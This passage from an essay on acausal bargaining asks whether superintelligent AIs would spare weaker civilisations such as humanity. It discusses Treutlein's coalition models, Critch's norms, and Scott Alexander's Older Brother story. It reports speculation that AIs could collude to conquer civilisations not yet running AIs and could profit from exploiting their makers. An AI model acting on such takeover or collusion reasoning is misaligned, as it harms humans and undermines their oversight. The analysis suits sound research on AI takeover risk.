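Rivals matter much less if the strong party wants as much as it can get. To a paperclip maximiser with linear values, a second civilisation's paperclips are worth as much as the first's, so neither supplier replaces the other. Competition can also help the weak party, because if two strong parties each want the batch and only one weak party can make it, the price rises towards 10.

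Weak suppliers that reason alike might avoid undercutting each other. If both charge 5.5 and each has an even chance of making the sale, each expects to gain 2.25. A supplier that cuts its price to 5 gains 4 if the other holds at 5.5, but expects only 2 if the other also cuts. An EDT agent would hold its price only if it thought the two decisions were more than 94% likely to match, and for smaller cuts the threshold is closer to 100%. Two copies of one civilisation might meet this threshold, but humans and a rival AI probably wouldn't.

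### Groups that do better by leaving

An outcome is in the *core* if no group could make a separate deal that was better for all its members. With two equal suppliers, the only outcome in the core gives the strong party 9 and the suppliers nothing. The Nash solution for three parties maximises the product of their gains. If they could divide the 9 units freely, each would gain 3, including the supplier that supplies nothing. The strong party and the other supplier could gain 4.5 each by making a separate deal, so the Nash solution lies outside the core. With 99 suppliers, the Nash solution would give the strong party 0.09, while the core would still give it 9.

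Treutlein considers this a problem for ECL because an agent can cooperate with some of the others and ignore the rest. In his first example, three agents get 3 each by working for themselves. Either of the first two can give up half a unit to provide 2.5 to the other, or choose an option that gives all three agents 2. The third agent can do little in return, because it must give up all 3 of its units to provide half a unit to each of the others.

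| | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First example** | | | |
| Each works for itself | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| The first two leave | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **Second example** | | | |
| Each works for itself | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| All three compromise | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| The first two leave | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Under the Nash solution, the third agent contributes nothing and gains the most. The first two would do better without it, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same defect. Every outcome in the core of this example leaves the third agent with exactly 3. Including it would be worthwhile only if it could give each of the others more than a quarter of a unit for every unit it gave up, but it can give only a sixth.

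Whether a group should leave also depends on what it expects the outsiders to do. Treutlein assumes, as in his other models, that each agent's utility is the sum of what the different agents produce for it. He also assumes that outsiders don't make threats, but may form their own groups and choose any strategy that is Pareto-optimal for their group. The group that leaves expects them to choose whichever of these strategies is worst for it. Under these assumptions, he proves that the core is never empty.

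The core can be empty if agents who leave a deal expect the remaining agents to respond with a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent pursues its own values. In the second example, when the agents work separately, each of the first two produces 5 for itself and, as a by-product, 5 for the third. The third also makes 5 for itself, so it gets 15 in total. If the first two instead work on a goal they share, they get 8 each, but the third gets only the 5 it makes itself. The compromise in the table is better for everyone than working separately, but the first two would leave it to get 8 each. The third won't accept less than 15, because it expects the others to go back to their separate projects if it leaves. No outcome gives them 8, 8 and 15, so no outcome is stable.

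If the third agent instead assumes the worst, it can count on only 5, and the outcome of 8, 8 and 5 becomes stable. The third agent then ends up much worse off than if nobody had made any deals. For example, two strong civilisations might pursue separate projects that happen to leave a lot of wilderness, which a weak civilisation values. If the strong civilisations then agree on a joint project that leaves none, the weak one loses the wilderness and may have nothing to offer them to change their minds.

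Treutlein suggests setting each agent's disagreement point at what it could get if the others made the efficient deals that were worst for it. There is then always a stable outcome that leaves nobody below that point, but the Nash solution may still be unstable. In the second example, everyone's disagreement point would be 5 and the Nash solution would give them 7, 7 and 11, so the first two would still leave. His paper leaves open how to choose a stable solution.

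Leaving a weak party out may be harder when nobody can communicate, since the strong parties all have to settle on the same smaller group. "Everyone" is a much easier group to agree on than "everyone who provides more than a quarter of a unit". This somewhat protects a weak party just below such a cutoff, but it protects humans less if the obvious smaller group is "all superintelligences".

### Norms against exploiting the weak

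Other agents could also stabilise a deal by refusing to trade with anyone who exploits the weak. In *acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that a civilisation should work out what many civilisations value and provide that, so that many of them reward it at once, rather than concentrate on deals with one partner at a time. He also thinks civilisations can influence which norms they all follow, partly through embargoes on certain kinds of trade.

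The norms he considers most likely concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, people's skin and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. For example, aliens would need our consent before visiting Earth. If enough civilisations enforced this norm, a strong party might leave a weak one alone even if the weak one had nothing to offer in return.

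*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) explains how civilisations with no common history could recognise the same norms as Schelling points. Critch imagines asking beings from every kind of successful civilisation whether stealing is good or bad, where each being tries to give the most common answer.

Critch expects respondents to answer that stealing is bad. A norm against stealing lets members of a civilisation make plans without devoting many resources to guarding what they have, and it benefits groups and whole civilisations in the same way. It is hard to describe a flourishing civilisation in which stealing counts as good without adding odd conditions. This difference between the two answers is easy to notice, so each respondent expects the others to notice it too. Critch thinks similar reasoning shows that it is bad for one civilisation to destroy another,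 or to permanently exclude a class of intelligent beings, such as humans or AIs, from cooperation.

Agents can recognise a norm without following it. Critch has known communities where everyone could have guessed that the agreed answer about premarital sex was "bad", even though most people were having it. He also strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey acausal norms. His argument therefore gives some reason to think a strong agent would know it was breaking a widely recognised norm, but much less reason to think it would lose anything by doing so.

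An embargo by other agents would make a strong agent lose some of its gains from trade if it exploited a weak one. Suppose an AI expects to gain 1,000 planets' worth of paperclips from distant partners, and 1% of that would come from partners who refuse to deal with exploiters. Exploiting a weak civilisation would lose it 10 planets' worth, which is enough to deter it from taking one planet but not 11. The partners also lose gains by refusing to trade, so those who care least about the norm against exploitation may leave the embargo and deal with the exploiter. An embargo can therefore be unstable for the same reason as Treutlein's three-way deals.

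A commenter on Critch's essay objects that some civilisations would agree that stealing is bad within the group but good when the victims are outsiders. Critch replies that stealing between groups is stealing at a larger scale, and that groups can also benefit from trading instead. Another commenter asks about stealing from civilisations with no causal connection to one's own, and isn't sure that Critch has given an argument against it. Critch expects that people will eventually use a notion of causation based on computation, which would remove the difference between the two cases. He doesn't develop this reply, though acausal deals depend on it.

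There might also be no single set of norms for distant agents to find. *Coalition Dynamics as Morality* raises this doubt about morality based on game theory, because the best approach depends on which universe one is in. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce strange equilibria. For example, if enough of them punish anyone who helps the weak, helping becomes risky.

### If someone stronger may be watching

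A strong agent may have a more selfish reason for restraint if it can't be sure it is the strongest. In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a new superintelligence calculates that an older one almost certainly exists and could destroy it. It simulates this "Older Brother" to negotiate a surrender, and learns that he is afraid too. When he first woke up, he couldn't know that he was the oldest, so he also planned for meeting someone stronger. They agree that the stronger will spare the weaker, either by adopting a mix of their values or by leaving it alone in its own star system.

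This agreement benefits superintelligences that value each additional star system less than the last, but not those that value star systems linearly. The same is true when two agents each have an even chance of gaining power. One reader of the story notes that a linear paperclip maximiser would prefer a 50.001% chance of filling the universe with paperclips to a guarantee of filling half of it.

Adding more superintelligences doesn't give a linear one more reason to make a deal. If 1,000 of them controlled one star system each, and the strongest would take them all without an agreement, then an agent that didn't know its rank would have one chance in 1,000 of getting 1,000 systems. That averages to one system, which is what it would keep under the agreement. It might still gain by avoiding the destruction of a war. An agent that learns it is the strongest may want to leave the agreement.

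This agreement covers only superintelligences. To protect their makers, Older Brother also demands that other superintelligences commit to sparing the species that would have created him, even in worlds where he never exists. He will destroy any that haven't. The younger one objects that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". Older Brother answers with the case of the man stranded in the desert, since he acts as if his policy could determine whether he ever exists.

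Several readers side with the younger superintelligence. An AI that is already making decisions can't undo its own creation, and an AI that it prevents from existing can't punish it. One reader suggests that existing AIs could make peace with each other and conquer every civilisation that hasn't yet built one, much as established firms might collude to keep out competitors. An AI that tried to punish them could lose, because their conquests might have given them more resources. Older Brother's answer might persuade an updateless agent whose policy doesn't take its own existence for granted, but such an agent is much more unusual than one that merely fears a stronger rival.

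The stronger agent might also be outside the world it is watching. In the comments on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch says it is reasonably likely that somebody is observing Earth in a simulation, or in what he calls a "vivarium", an artificial world built as a home for new life. He thinks the observers would judge how dangerous we are by how we treat other sentient beings. An AI that had conquered everything it could see could still worry about such observers. But, as with rival simulators, this would give it a reason to be kind only if it expected more from observers who value kindness than from those who value something else.

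### Whom would a norm protect?

Soares doubts that a weak civilisation can rely on other agents to protect it. He denies that most agents, weighted by their wealth, punish those who exploit agents as unconditionally cooperative as his rock. He adds that if many evolved species release AIs they cannot check, AIs have much to gain by exploiting those species. Friendly aliens could compensate an AI for sparing people, but Soares expects them to do most of their good in universes where an aligned AI is already in charge, because flourishing civilisations take fewer resources to support there. These are his guesses about distant agents, and Critch has no data on them either.

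A review of *acausal normalcy* points out that the usual reason to be nice to others is to get them to be nice in return, a reason that matters less to an agent with little to fear from them. The reviewer also finds it unclear who counts as "others". Humans might not be advanced enough, or their treatment of animals might already have marked them as defectors, whom other civilisations may exploit in turn.

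Critch's definition of stealing has a similar gap. It covers only victims "capable of mutual coordination" and leaves out predation that is stable enough for everyone to anticipate. A strong party that exploited a helpless one in the same way for a million years might not be stealing by this definition.

A commenter on the essay thinks norms clearly make sense between parties whose power differs by a few orders of magnitude, but isn't sure they would stop massively powerful agents from trampling far weaker ones, and would need more persuading that they protect grass. Critch replies that grass can have almost no moral value and still have some. That small amount could determine whether a weak party gets a small request granted. If a superintelligence used a trillionth of the reachable universe for beings that matter very little to it, they would get about 40 billion star systems, though humans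 would have to share these with everything else in the same position.

The norms might also suit the strong better than the weak. Critch expects very large civilisations to have a disproportionate influence on the common answer. Wei Dai, another commenter, says he regularly shuts down AI coding agents that are going in the wrong direction and takes back their resources. He imagines a civilisation that works the same way internally, with countless agents serving one superintelligence. It took over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of war. Its members might think it wasteful to ask permission before taking resources, or the question of stealing might never come up. If civilisations like that own most of the universe's wealth, "stealing is bad" may not be the obvious answer, and their members would have little reason to extend the norm to humans.

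One commenter asks whether exploiting sentient beings that have no effective power is good or bad, and predicts that the common answer would be "good". Critch disagrees because he thinks sentient beings would generally want a kind of cosmic insurance contract against becoming powerless themselves. This reason is weaker for a superintelligence that is confident of keeping its power. The commenter also observes that no powerful agents have arrived to stop humans from mistreating weaker beings on Earth. Critch replies that observers may be judging us now, or that aliens may judge us when we meet them. He says he isn't at all confident about how widely agents follow the norm of mercy, but has some hope that many do.
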